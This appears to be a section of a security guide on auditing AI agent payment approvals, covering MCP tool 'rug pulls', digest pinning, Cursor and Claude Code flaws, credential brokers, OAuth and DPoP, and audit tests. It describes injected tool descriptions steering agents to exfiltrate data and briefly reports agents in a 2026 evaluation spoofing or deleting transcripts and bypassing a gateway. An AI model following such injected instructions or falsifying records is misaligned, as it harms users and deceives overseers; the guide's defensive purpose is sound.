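7. **File links.** Get approval to change a harmless test file through a link, then point the link at a second file. Repeat this with a link in one of the parent folders and with the executor paused after its check. The product passes if the second file never changes.

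8. **Facts outside the tool's records.** Close supplier 17's account at the mock bank without changing the company's database. The product passes if it reports the failed payment accurately, doesn't look for another account by itself, and asks for a new approval before paying elsewhere.

9. **Unnamed effects.** Approve a harmless command, then change a file that it relies on so that it also writes a marker file elsewhere. Use a separate monitor to record what happens. The product passes if isolation blocks the extra write or the approver sees it before it takes effect. A log entry afterwards is useful, but it isn't a pass.

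## Approved tools and settings that later change

The payment to supplier 17 also depends on an approval given months before the invoice arrived, when someone connected the accounting server to the agent and clicked "allow". Users approve servers, plug-ins and project settings this way, often only once, and the host then loads them whenever it starts. If the accounting server now runs different code, `pay_supplier` may no longer do what it did when someone approved it, even if the approver reads an accurate card and the digest matches. Security researchers call a tool that becomes harmful after approval a *rug pull*.

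Several parts can change, and a check on one usually misses the others.

| What can change | Example | What the host should compare |
|---|---|---|
| Launch command | The entry "accounting" now starts a different program | The whole entry, including arguments and environment variables |
| Package version | The same command installs a newer release | The exact version and a digest of the installed files |
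| Description and input schema | `pay_supplier` accepts a new argument | The complete tool definition |
| List of tools | The server adds `change_supplier_account` | The approved tools, listed separately for each server |
| Behaviour of a remote server | The service sends the money to another account | Nothing on the customer's machine reveals this |

### The Cursor flaw

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. When a user opened a project, Cursor read the project's MCP settings and asked the user to approve any new entry. Each entry has a name, a command and the command's arguments, but Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) reported in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor attached the approval only to the name. An attacker could add a harmless entry to a shared project, wait for a colleague to approve it and then replace the command. Cursor would then run the new command without asking every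 time the colleague opened the project.

The flaw affected Cursor versions 1.2.4 and earlier and has a severity of 7.2 out of 10, according to the CVE Program's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025). An attacker needed write access to the branches the user was working on or to files on the user's machine. On a shared project, every contributor may have that access, though most strangers would not.

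The researchers reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the problem, so the researchers tested the new version. It prompted the user to approve any change to an entry, even an added space, and didn't apply the change until the user accepted it.

Asking the user to approve changed settings again is not enough if the agent can bypass the approval prompt. SecurityWeek describes a related flaw, CVE-2025-54135, in which Cursor's agent could create an MCP settings file without approval, so an outsider could inject text that led it to add a new server. The record of what the user approved needs the same protection as the settings. If it is stored in the project folder, a contributor can change the command and the record together.

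### What to pin

*Pinning* means storing a digest of what someone approved and refusing to load anything that doesn't match it. The digest works as it does for an action, so most of the difficulty is choosing what to hash.

A hash of a tool's description misses a changed launch command because of the order in which a local server starts:

```text
1. The host runs the launch command.
2. The server starts.
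3. The host asks for the list of tools and receives their descriptions.
```

A malicious command can do its damage before the host has a description to compare. The new program can also return the old description word for word, so the comparison passes. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* defines a tool fingerprint as a hash of the description and schema. The fingerprint can catch changes to either, but on its own it would miss the attack on Cursor.

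The command can also stay the same while the code behind it changes. If the command names a package without a version, or specifies "latest", the next start may install a new release. Security engineer Boris Cipot, quoted in *MCP rug-pull attack worries mount* (Mello, 2026), compares rug pulls to this well-known danger in package managers. The host should therefore pin the package's exact version and the files it installs, including its dependencies.

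Even for the tool definition itself, the description is a poor choice. The developer jkelly-dev1, in *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal test project, changed tool definitions in eight harmful ways and three harmless ones, then compared different digests:

| What the digest covers | Harmful changes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Name and description | 2 of 8 | 1 of 3 |
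| Every field the protocol defines | 6 of 8 | 1 of 3 |
| The complete definition as received | 7 of 8 | 1 of 3 |

In all four rows, the software first sorted the fields and resolved references within the schema. This reduced false alarms without causing the digest to miss more attacks. The remaining false alarm came from a change in spacing. Ignoring spaces and invisible characters eliminated that alarm, but the digest then missed an attack that used hidden characters to reverse the displayed text. The developer chose the eight attacks, so the order of the rows is more informative than the exact counts.

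One change that the description hash missed marks an argument so that the host copies its value into a web request header. If the argument is an access token, every proxy on the route can read it. Another missed change relabels a tool as read-only, so a gate that lets read-only tools run without approval would let it through. This is one reason the Model Context Protocol requires clients to distrust such labels unless they trust the server.

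A tool's schema can refer to a document at another web address, and whoever controls that document can change what the tool accepts without changing the tool's definition. None of the digests detected this attack. The host should reject any definition with such a reference or pin a copy of the document along with the definition.

Pinning is more reliable than counting on the model to notice a suspicious change, because a pin gives the same result whichever model the customer uses. When jkelly-dev1 tried five of the changes on two models, in 120 calls, most made no measurable difference to what the models did, so they mainly deceived the person who had approved the tool. The models responded differently to a schema with a new argument whose default was an outside web address. Claude Opus 5 refused all six times, while GPT-5.6 Terra called the tool all six times. It left the new argument empty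 but included another that the approved schema didn't contain.

A pin also has to be tied to a particular server. In another of jkelly-dev1's tests, a second server used the first one's name, offered an identical tool and inherited the first tool's approval. The attack failed when the pin was tied to the launch command in the host's own settings. For a remote server, the pin can be tied to the web address instead.

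### When to compare

The host should check the launch command and package before it starts a server, and check the tool definitions before the model receives them. Checking only when the agent calls a tool is too late, because a description can contain instructions that affect how the agent uses other tools. PolicyLayer's *MCP rug pull* recounts a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, in which a server offered a "fact of the day". On its second launch, the server supplied a new description without triggering a new approval request. The description told the agent to send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker through a separate, legitimate WhatsApp server.

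The current MCP specification, from July 2026, does not require one either. It lets a server's list of tools change over time. A server that supports change notices should send one when the list changes, but only to clients that have asked for them. The list must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of other requests, so a server that swaps its tools after the tenth call breaks the rules. A hostile server can ignore these rules or leave out the notice.

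Notices are still useful for honest changes. The official TypeScript software kit sends one automatically when a tool's description is edited, according to its Model Context Protocol documentation, but the client may ignore it. A user reports in a feature request on Cursor's forum that Cursor's command-line agent ignores these notices and fetches the new list only after a restart. A reviewer who changes a tool mid-session could see the agent keep the old list and mistake this for a working defence.

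The July version also requires a server to attach a lifetime to each tool list. The client should treat the list as fresh for that long, although the server may change its tools sooner (Model Context Protocol, *Caching*, 2026). A hostile server can therefore influence how long its change goes unnoticed. In jkelly-dev1's simulation of 12 planned calls 30 seconds apart, a client that accepted a five-minute lifetime would have made nine calls after the server changed its tools. Limiting the lifetime to one minute reduced this to one call. Fetching the list before every call reduced it to zero but took 12 requests instead of two. A sensible compromise is to fetch a new list before each payment and use the stored one for harmless reads.

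The specification also lets a client use an expired list if it can't fetch a new one. For a payment, the host should wait.

The rule for installation is stricter. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), a proposal that the protocol has adopted, requires clients with one-click installation to show the complete launch command and get the user's consent. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* has the same requirement for connecting a new local server. Because these rules apply only when a server is first added, a product could meet them and still have Cursor's old flaw.

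A proposal called SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a SHA-256 digest for every tool. It was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design record for a product that governs MCP servers. In late November, the Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals still didn't include it. Even if it becomes part of the protocol, the host should compute the digest itself, because a malicious server could send a changed tool with the old digest.

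### What to do on a mismatch

MCP Hangar requires an administrator to approve each tool's digest. Its developers rejected automatic pinning on first use because it would accept whatever the server sent first, which they considered a security risk. Each organisation chooses whether a mismatch with the approved digest creates a log entry, gives a warning or blocks the tool. Only blocking prevents the changed tool from running, so a reviewer should count logging and warnings as monitoring.

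The new approval request should show the old and new versions side by side. If the user refuses, the host should keep the approved version or disable the tool, and the refusal should still apply after a restart.

A tool may also change while a payment is waiting for approval. If the action descriptor includes a digest of the tool's definition as well as the version number, the executor will refuse the payment.

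### Behaviour that no local hash can detect

If the accounting service runs on a vendor's servers, the customer's machine receives only tool definitions and results. The vendor, or someone who has broken into its systems, can replace the code that handles `pay_supplier` and leave the definition unchanged. Every digest on the customer's side will still match, even if the new code sends the money to a different account. The server can also return a normal-looking result, so the agent has no reason to report a problem.

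Pinning is stronger for a local program because it can cover the code itself, but identical code can still behave differently later. PolicyLayer describes servers that behave harmlessly until a date, a number of calls, a particular argument or an external signal triggers the harmful code. A pin shows that the program hasn't changed since someone approved it, but it also preserves any harmful code that was already there.

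In these cases, the customer has to limit what the tool can do. A local server that needs to contact only the bank should have no other network access. Locking the account in the bank request works only if the company's own executor sends the payment. If the remote service sends it, the company has to compare the bank's records with the approvals afterwards.

### Signed releases

A publisher's digital signature lets customers check who published a release. Unlike a pin, this check still works when the publisher releases a new version, but it doesn't show that the new version is safe.

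The package `postmark-mcp`, which let agents send email through the service Postmark, illustrates the difference. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, an independent developer released fifteen versions that worked as advertised, then released version 1.0.16, which secretly copied every email to the developer's own server. If the developer had signed every version, the signature on 1.0.16 would have been as valid as the others.

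Postmark had nothing to do with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm, the registry that distributed the package. A stricter signature check that accepted only releases signed with Postmark's own key would have rejected even the harmless versions. Signature checks are therefore most useful when the customer already knows whose key to expect.

Pinning version 1.0.15 would have kept out the backdoor until someone approved the update, but that person would still have had to notice the backdoor. Pinning also preserves old flaws. A company that had pinned Cursor at 1.2.4 would have remained vulnerable to CVE-2025-54136. It makes sense to use signatures to decide whose releases to consider and pins to decide which release runs.

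### Whether anyone has been harmed

PolicyLayer, which sells controls for MCP, found no publicly named victim of a rug pull in production as of 19 April 2026. It excludes `postmark-mcp` because it considers the package malicious from the first installation.

The primary reports contradict that reason. Postmark says the attacker built trust over 15 versions before adding the backdoor, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) records that the package "turned malicious in v1.0.16". Anyone who updated from an earlier version got a harmful change to a tool they had already accepted. Users who first installed 1.0.16 got a tool that was already malicious, so each description fits some users.

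The number of people affected is less certain. Koi, the security company that discovered the backdoor, reported 1,500 downloads a week and use in hundreds of developers' workflows, but a download doesn't show that someone sent email through the package. Postmark says the package stole users' emails. This evidence suggests that a rug pull has harmed real users outside the laboratory, although none are named in these accounts.

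Tenable reports that nobody exploited the Cursor flaw before its disclosure, and the CVE record, last updated on 4 August 2025, lists no known exploitation.

### The cost of asking again

Most changes are ordinary updates. *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, a practitioner's guide from trackr.live, describes a developer who updates a package whose maintainer has reworded three descriptions. Each rewording triggers an alert, and the hashes don't show whether it is an attack. Frequent requests also add to approval fatigue.

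The guide recommends sending changes that come with a new version number to a re-approval queue instead of the security team. This is reasonable as long as the new version stays blocked while it is in the queue, because a change with a new version number can still be unsafe, as `postmark-mcp` 1.0.16 was.

Companies can reduce the number of approval requests by reviewing each update once for everyone. If 200 developers use the same ten servers and each server updates monthly, asking every developer produces 2,000 requests a month, while a central review produces ten. The reviewer should see all the changes in an update together. With a local package, developers can keep using the old version during the review. A remote server may have already replaced the old version, so blocking the new one can interrupt work. The company should decide in advance which tools it can do without for a day.

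With its fix, Cursor requests approval again even if the only change to the settings is an added space. Hashing a canonical form of the settings would avoid requests caused by formatting changes, but the hash must still reflect spaces inside a command or its arguments, since they can change what runs.

### Tests

Auditors should first approve a harmless version and confirm that it loads without another approval request. They should then change one part at a time, because a product may detect a new description but not a new command. Unless a test states otherwise, the product passes if it requests approval before loading the changed part and a refusal remains in effect after a restart.

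1. **Launch command and settings.** Keep the entry's name and change its command so that it writes a harmless marker file. Repeat this with one argument, an environment variable, a plug-in and any project setting that can run code. The request must appear before the marker file does.

2. **Package.** Publish a new test release under the same name and restart the host without changing the command. Then change a file inside the installed package but keep its version number. The request must appear before any of the new code runs, including installation scripts.

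3. **Tool definition.** Change the description, the schema, the title and the read-only label separately. Then point the schema to an outside document and edit that document. The request must appear before the model receives the new definition, and the product may also pass the last case by refusing outside references.

4. **List of tools.** Add a tool, then remove an approved one and bring it back with a different schema. Do this during a session and again between sessions, with and without a change notice. An approval for the server must not automatically cover the new tool.

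5. **Server identity.** Connect a second server that reports the first one's name and offers an identical tool. The host must ask for approval of the second server.

6. **Stored lists.** Give the tool list a lifetime of one day, change `pay_supplier` after the host has fetched it and request a payment. Then make the list unavailable and request another. The product passes if it detects the first change before paying and makes no payment while it can't check the list.

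7. **The stored pins.** From the agent's account and from a branch of the project, try to edit or delete the record of approved digests. The product passes if both attempts fail or cause it to ask again. If it accepts the next version it sees as a new starting point, that is a finding.

8. **Remote behaviour.** Keep the definition the same and have a test server send the payment to a different mock account. No request for approval can appear, because the host has nothing to compare. The product passes if a restriction outside the server stops the payment or a comparison with the bank's ledger reports it. A vendor that claims its pins cover this case fails.

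9. **Ordinary updates.** Install a month's worth of real updates and count the requests. The process passes if the number stays within a limit that the company set beforehand, every request shows what changed, and no update runs before someone approves it.

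## How the tool stores and uses credentials

Every check so far assumes that the agent can pay supplier 17 only through the tool. If the agent can read the company's payment key, it can contact the bank itself. The bank receives a valid key and pays, however good the approval card and the digest are.

Most such keys are *bearer* credentials, which work for anyone who has a copy. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual arrangement "authorization by exposure". To let an agent perform one action, the operator gives it the key itself, and the agent can then repeat that action. An attacker who gets a copy through a single injected message can use the key without the agent. The paper cites an audit that found exploitable credential leaks in 520 of 17,022 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent.

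Even an agent that isn't hostile can bypass an external gateway. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) connected two agent runtimes to one but left their own shell, file and web tools enabled. The model used those tools for the sensitive action and never called the gateway.

### Keys in the agent's environment or files

In the simplest design, the operator puts the bank key in a configuration file or an *environment variable*, a named value that a program receives when it starts. The agent starts a payment program, which reads the key and calls the bank. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) steers many local servers toward this design by telling those that communicate with the host through standard input and output to take credentials from the environment.

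By default, a program passes its environment variables to every program it starts. A key in a developer's shell settings therefore reaches the agent and all its commands, although nobody meant to share it. *Secure Agents setup* (Potiuk, 2026), a design for Apache Software Foundation projects, starts the agent through a wrapper that keeps a short list of variables and drops the rest. A developer can add one credential for one session. However, one variable on the list points to a background program that uses the developer's SSH keys to log in to other machines. An agent that can reach this program can use those keys without reading them.

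Potiuk's setup also lets GitHub's command-line program read its token file but blocks the agent's own file-reading tool from opening it. This prevents the agent from picking up the token by accident. But the exception covers any command in the sandbox, so a script the agent writes could presumably read the file too.

A hardware security key never lets its secret leave the device, so the secret can't be copied. In Potiuk's setup, the device signs code changes only after the developer touches it, and each touch is valid for 15 seconds. Touching the device doesn't show the developer what it is signing, and a second request within those 15 seconds would also be signed without another touch.

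Removing credentials from files and variables may not be enough on a rented cloud machine. Model Context Protocol warns that programs on these machines can often get credentials from an internal network address, so the agent must not be able to reach that address.

### One token for several services

Remote services usually use OAuth, a family of standards that lets an application act for a user without the user's password. An *authorization server* issues the application a *token*, which the application sends with each request.

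In a design called *token passthrough*, the agent's client sends the user's token to the accounting server, and the accounting server forwards the same token to the bank. MCP forbids this. Anyone who breaks into either service can use the token at the other. A client can also send the token directly to the bank and bypass any limits the accounting server enforces. The bank's log may also name the wrong party. In the permitted design, the accounting server gets its own token from the bank's authorization server, so the client's token is useless at the bank.

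Separate tokens can still go to the wrong application if a server reuses an old consent. Suppose the accounting server has one fixed identity at the bank, and the bank stores a record in the user's browser that the user accepted it. An attacker registers a new application with the accounting server and gets the user to open a link. The bank recognises the accounting server and skips the consent screen, so the attacker's application can gain access to the user's account. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires such servers to get consent for each newly registered application before sending the user to the bank.

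### A broker that adds the key

With a credential broker, the agent never receives the key:

1. The agent requests a payment and refers to a credential by name, such as `bank-main`.
2. The approver allows the payment, and the executor checks the digest.
3. The broker finds the key, adds it to the approved request and sends the request to the bank.
4. The broker removes any secrets from the bank's reply and returns the rest.

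The agent can't steal the key in this design, but it can still try to get the broker to use it. A broker that adds the key to any request it receives is almost as useful to an attacker as the key itself. The broker should either accept requests only from the executor or do its own check of the approval.

The broker also has to control which key it uses and where it sends that key. If the agent can write `bank-admin` after someone has approved `bank-main`, a valid approval releases the key to a more powerful account, so the descriptor should name the executing identity. If the agent can change the bank's address, the broker may send the key to an attacker. Each key should have a fixed list of addresses, and the broker should not send the key if it is redirected to any other address.

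### A token for one operation

In the narrowest design, the executor requests a new token after approval. The token specifies the payee's account and the amount, has a unique identifier, and expires within a minute or so. The bank checks all of this and accepts the token only once.

Existing standards provide part of this design. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a reference architecture from the internet company Cloudflare, recommends OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693), which can turn a broad token into one for a particular service, resource or kind of action. Token exchange alone doesn't limit the token to one payment of 1,200 euros. A program with a one-minute token for "making payments" could make many payments in that minute, so the bank has to check the amount, the payee and the number of uses. Silverlock's design issues a token for each task and has the tool authorise each action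 within the task separately.

### What an attacker would get

The table assumes that each design works as intended. In the three designs without a broker, the middle column gives the closest equivalent.

| Design | Compromised agent | Compromised broker | Stolen log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in environment or files | The key, and payments from any machine until somebody revokes it | No broker, but any program under the same account can probably read the key | The key, if any program printed it |
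| One token passed through | The token, if the agent can read it, for every service that accepts it | The server in the middle has the token of every user it serves | Any token that a service on the route logged, until it expires |
| Broker | No key, but the agent can request payments and exploit gaps in the broker's checks | Every key that the broker can unlock | Names of credentials and details of payments, unless the broker logs complete requests |
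| Token for one operation | At most the approved payment | The issuer can create tokens for any payment within its authority | Usually a spent or expired token |

A token that authorizes only one operation limits the damage best, but few outside services are likely to check a payee and an amount inside a token. A broker works with services that accept only an ordinary key, so it is the more practical choice for most companies. If a bank supports single-operation tokens, the broker can request and use them, which also keeps unused tokens away from the agent.

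A firewall that lets only the broker contact the bank adds some protection, because a key that leaks inside the company then won't work from the agent's machine. The key may still work from the attacker's machine unless the bank also restricts which addresses it accepts requests from.

### Limits on a token

Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server can conform to the protocol without any of the limits below. The July 2026 version sets these rules for remote servers that use it:

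| Limit | What it restricts | MCP rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The kinds of action | Clients should request only what they need. A server that needs more should answer with error 403 and name the missing scopes. | RFC 6750 |
| Audience | The service that may accept the token | Clients must name the server in each token request. Servers must refuse tokens meant for another service. | RFC 8707 |
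| Expiry | How long the token works | Authorization servers should issue short-lived tokens. Servers must answer an expired token with error 401. | OAuth 2.1 draft |

A scope such as "create payments" doesn't specify that the payment is 1,200 euros to supplier 17, so it can't replace an approval. Scopes also tend to grow. When a server requires an additional scope, the client should request it together with the scopes it already had. If the server's first refusal doesn't name any scopes, the client requests every scope the server lists. Silverlock's design sets a ceiling on scopes when the task starts, and no later request can raise it. Without a ceiling, an agent that began by reading invoices could end up with a token that also lets it pay them.

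A token's *audience* is the service for which the authorization server issued it. Clients must name the intended service when they request a token, even if the authorization server ignores the name, so a correct request doesn't prove that the token is restricted to that service. Fett, Campbell and colleagues write in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* that audience restrictions have proved too cumbersome for many deployments, so reviewers should expect to find servers that don't check a token's audience.

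A client that works with several authorization servers must also keep them separate, because an attacker who controls one may try to collect a code or token that another issued. The July version requires clients to check the issuer's name whenever a response includes it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the new version also reinforces that a client's credentials belong to the authorization server that issued them.

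These rules don't define "short-lived," so a company has to set its own maximum lifetime for access tokens. It should also ask about *refresh tokens*, which let a client get new access tokens without the user. Someone who steals a refresh token can keep getting access after an access token expires. For applications that can't store a secret securely, such as programs on a user's computer, the authorization server must replace the refresh token regularly.

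*Revocation* cancels a token before it expires, but it works only if the service can detect it. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. If somebody revokes a one-hour token after ten minutes, such a service could accept it for another 50 minutes. A broad token is also harder to revoke because revoking it stops everything else that depends on it.

### Proof of possession

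*Proof of possession* requires the sender to show that it has a private key as well as the token. DPoP, the standard by Fett and colleagues (RFC 9449), works as follows:

1. The client creates a key pair and uses the private key to sign its token request.
2. The authorization server ties the new token to the client's public key.
3. The client signs a new proof for every request. The proof includes the request's method and web address, the time, a unique identifier and a digest of the token.
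4. The service checks the signature and confirms that the proof and the token belong to the same key.

DPoP binds a token to a private key, so someone who finds the token in a log can't use it without the key. But code that controls the client can make the client sign, so DPoP adds little protection if the agent can use the key. In Silverlock's design, the runtime holds the private key and the model never receives the token.

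The DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request, where the payment details usually are. If both payments go to the same web address, a proof made for a payment of 1,200 euros to supplier 17 is also valid for one of 12,000 euros to supplier 18. DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to protect the body in transit, but this doesn't prevent changes made before the request leaves the tool. Silverlock addresses this by freezing the complete request, authorising that version and sending it unchanged. The approval digest serves the same purpose in an approval gate.

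MCP's authorization page lists ten standards but not DPoP, so a company that wants proof of possession has to check that its client, authorization server and service all support it. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700), by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, is the usual benchmark for OAuth in general and advises against several older ways of using it. Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues are drafting an update, which they last revised in July 2026.

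### aiAuthZ: a broker without its own test

Kodathala, who also led the study of approval gates, built aiAuthZ as a gateway on a separate machine. Users sign each message with a secret key, so the gateway can identify whose request an agent is carrying out. The gateway then checks the tool call against rules that the agent can't read or change, and returns "allow" or "deny".

The credential broker keeps secrets only on the gateway. The agent refers to them by name, and the gateway fills them in after it allows the call. An agent that bypasses the gateway should therefore find no long-lived key to use.

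By default, however, aiAuthZ only returns a verdict and the agent's runtime carries out the action, so the runtime would need the key. The broker protects the key only if the operator turns on an optional component that sends approved requests from the gateway.

Kodathala tested the gateway's decisions but did not test the broker. Kodathala ran fifteen language models through up to eight attack scenarios each. One model refused all eight, two attempted a dangerous call in five, and the rest did so in two to four. The gateway blocked every attempt, though Kodathala acknowledges that this follows almost directly from rules that denied those tools to the caller. In a banking test, the gateway blocked all seven calls that would have helped the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

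Kodathala reports that a decision added at most 0.03 milliseconds. That figure supposedly includes two encrypted database writes, which seems very fast, but it excludes adding a key or contacting a bank. No experiment tested whether a secret appears in a reply or a log, or whether it is sent to a changed address. The broker is a sensible design, but a reviewer has to test for these leaks in each installation.

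Auditors should also check two assumptions. The first is that no attacker controls the gateway's machine, since anyone who does can defeat the design. The second is that a user's signing key is not on the same computer as the agent, since the agent may otherwise be able to sign messages as that user.

### SUDP: an approval that unlocks the secret

A broker can normally use its keys at any time and relies on its own code to wait for approval. In the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP), by Yu and colleagues, the broker, called a custodian, stores the keys encrypted and can't decrypt them until an approver acts.

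1. The agent makes its usual request, with a reference in place of the key.
2. The custodian turns the request into a canonical form and adds a nonce.
3. The approver's device displays the operation. The approver's passkey signs a digest of the operation and the nonce, and also produces a key that unlocks the store.
4. The custodian marks the nonce as used and checks the signature and the expiry time.
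5. It unlocks the store, uses the secret for the approved request and returns only the result.

A thief who copies the custodian's disk gets only encrypted data. A bug that skips the approval check is also less serious, because the custodian still lacks the key to the store.

This protection lapses during each operation. To make one payment, the custodian decrypts the whole store in its memory, so an attacker who controls the custodian at that moment gets every secret in the store, not just the bank key. Standing grants make this worse because the custodian must keep the unlocking key for as long as the grant lasts. Yu and colleagues suggest running the custodian in hardware that protects its memory. A company could also reduce the loss by keeping its most powerful keys in separate stores.

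SUDP guarantees that the custodian doesn't return its stored keys, but the result can still contain other secrets. If the bank's reply includes a new access token, the agent may receive it.

| Type of evidence | What Yu and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Measured | A complete call took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 for a direct call with a bearer token. The test ran on one machine with a simulated passkey, so it leaves out the time a person needs. |
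| Built | Working code for all three roles, with tests and a demonstration in which the custodian and the agent's side run as separate processes. |
| Proved on paper | The agent gets no reusable secret, and each execution stays within what the approver signed, under stated assumptions. |
| Left to future work | Computer-checked proofs, and a study of how much effort the approvals cost in real use. |

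The proofs assume that the approver's device shows the complete operation, that the descriptor contains every field that matters, and that nothing can change the request afterwards. Earlier tests examine these properties, so SUDP depends on a good approval gate and can't replace one. The proofs also don't cover logs, crash reports and telemetry, where keys often leak.

### A key that left before the user agreed

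A January 2026 advisory described how Claude Code could leak a user's Anthropic API key before any approval step. Claude Code has a setting for the address where it sends model requests. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), a project's settings file could change this address to an attacker's. When a user opened the project, Claude Code read the file and sent requests that could contain the key to the new address before asking whether the user trusted the project.

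The flaw affected versions before 2.0.65, which fixed it. Users with automatic updates already had the fix when GitHub's *GHSA-jh7p-qr78-84p7* (2026) appeared on 21 January. An assessment dated the same day in the MITRE record lists no known exploitation.

An approval gate couldn't have stopped this leak because the agent hadn't requested a tool call. Asking users first whether they trust the project helps, but a user who says yes could still send the key to the wrong address without noticing. The tool should also send the key only to approved addresses, or show the new address and ask before sending the key there.

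*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), from the security company Check Point, reported both this flaw and CVE-2025-59536, which let a project's configuration run commands on the user's machine. Kodathala rates the severity of CVE-2025-59536 at 8.7 out of 10. A command that runs under the user's account can often read the keys in its environment, so both flaws put credentials at risk.

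### Tests

Use fake credentials that work only at the mock bank. Before each test, confirm that an ordinary approved payment goes through.

1. **Marked secret.** Replace the bank key with a unique fake one. Run one approved payment, one refused payment and one that the mock bank rejects with an error that repeats the key, then crash the executor and the broker during a fourth. Search prompts, approval screens, logs, error messages, the environments and command lines of child processes, crash reports and telemetry. Look for fragments and common encodings as well, and plant a second marker in a log to confirm that the search works. The product passes if the key appears only in the broker's protected storage and in requests to the bank.

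2. **Direct call.** From the agent's account, collect every credential it can read or use, including those from the cloud machine and from background login programs. Call the mock bank with each one, without the gate. The product passes if no payment goes through.

3. **Wrong service.** Send the accounting server a valid token meant for another service, then send the accounting server's token to the bank. Also inspect what the accounting server sends to the bank. The product passes if both services refuse the wrong token and the accounting server never forwards the client's token.

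4. **Scope.** Start with a token that can only read invoices and have the agent request a payment. The product passes if it refuses the payment or asks someone to allow the wider access, and if that permission doesn't count as approval of the payment.

5. **Revocation.** Approve a payment, pause before execution, revoke the credential and continue. Repeat the test with a refresh token and in the middle of a batch. The product passes if payments stop within the time that the company has set and the agent can't get a replacement by itself.

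6. **Swapped account.** Approve a payment from `bank-main`, then change the credential's name to `bank-admin` or another customer's account. The product passes if the broker refuses and logs the attempt.

7. **Changed destination.** Point the bank's address to a second test server through the request, the project settings and a redirect. The product passes if the second server never receives the key. A refusal after the key has arrived is a failure.

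8. **Stolen token.** If the product promises proof of possession, copy a token to another machine and use it without the private key. Then change the payment amount inside the tool after the approval but before the client signs the proof. The product passes if the bank refuses the first request and the executor refuses the second.

9. **Untrusted project.** Open a new project whose settings redirect model requests to a test server, and don't answer the trust prompt. The product passes if the server receives nothing. Then accept the prompt and check that the key still goes only to an address that the user or the company has approved.

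10. **Copied store.** If the vendor says that a stolen disk reveals no secrets, copy the broker's storage to another machine and try to recover the marked key using everything on the disk. Repeat this while a standing grant is active. The product passes if both attempts fail.

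## What a hosted service can observe and prove

Suppose a company keeps its agent and its bank key on its own machines but buys the approval gate from a vendor. The vendor's dashboard lists the payment to supplier 17 as "approved and verified". Whether the vendor could have verified anything depends on which parts of the payment passed through its servers.

Products divide the work in four main ways:

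- **Everything local.** The agent, gate, executor and records all sit on the customer's machines. backtrader-mcp works this way.
- **Hosted approval service.** The vendor collects the approver's answer, but a local executor holds the bank key and makes the payment.
- **Hosted gateway.** The agent runs locally, but the vendor's server holds the key and makes the payment.
- **Fully hosted agent.** The agent, its tools and its credentials are all on the vendor's servers.

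| Can the vendor... | Everything local | Hosted approval service | Hosted gateway | Fully hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| see the action's content? | No | Only if the customer sends it | Yes | Yes, with the conversation and files behind it |
| see its digest? | No | Yes | Yes, and compute it | Yes, and compute it |
| see the approver's screen? | No | No, but it knows what it sent if it serves the card | As for the approval service | As for the approval service |
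| use the credential? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| observe the execution? | No | No, it gets a report from the customer's machine | Yes, for payments it makes | Yes, for actions from its servers |
| observe the result? | No | No, again only a report | It receives the bank's reply | It receives the bank's reply |
| prevent the action? | No | Only if the local executor waits for its answer | Yes, unless the agent has another route to the bank | Yes, on its own servers |

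The first column assumes that the product sends no telemetry, which a reviewer has to check.

A vendor with more of these abilities can prove more, but the customer also has to trust it more. For example, the operator of a hosted gateway could make a payment that nobody requested and write a matching log entry.

### What a matching digest leaves open

The hosted approval service is the easiest of the four to overrate, because it can use sound cryptography and still observe very little. Suppose someone has modified the local executor:

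```text
09:05  approver's answer   "yes" to digest 7c1e...
09:06  local executor      pays 12,000 EUR to supplier 18
09:06  report to service   "completed, digest 7c1e..."
09:06  service             digests match: verified
```

The service compared two digests and they were equal. This shows that whoever sent the report had the approved digest, which had been on the local machine since 09:05, but it doesn't show which payment the bank received.

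The service also can't determine what the approver's screen showed, because a false card can accompany any digest. If the executor makes a payment without contacting the service, the service's records contain nothing unusual.

Vendors sometimes have the local program sign its reports. The signature proves that a report was signed with the program's key, but a modified program can sign a false report. If the agent can also use the key, the signature doesn't even prove that the report came from the local program.

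Agents have already tried to falsify such evidence. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) summarises research groups METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked the software platform Hugging Face during a 2026 security evaluation. The investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcripts, and a few successful demonstrations of spoofed tool calls.

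A hosted approval service can record which approver's key signed which digest and when, refuse to accept the same approval twice, and keep its copy of the record where the customer's staff can't edit it. This helps against an insider who wants to rewrite past approvals, but not against someone who controls the executor.

### Why holding the credential matters

If the bank key exists only in the vendor's gateway, a modified local program can still send false reports, but it can't pay anyone because the bank won't act without the key. The vendor can therefore block payments. As with any credential broker, this works only if the agent can't get a second key or use another account.

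*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a proposal submitted to the IETF, divides products into three classes on this basis. In the strongest class, the system that carries out the action, such as a bank's payment system, checks the approval and refuses to act without it. In the middle class, a layer between the agent and the credential checks the approval, which protects well against a compromised agent but not against an operator who can change the layer's code. In the weakest class, actions run independently of the product, which only produces evidence.

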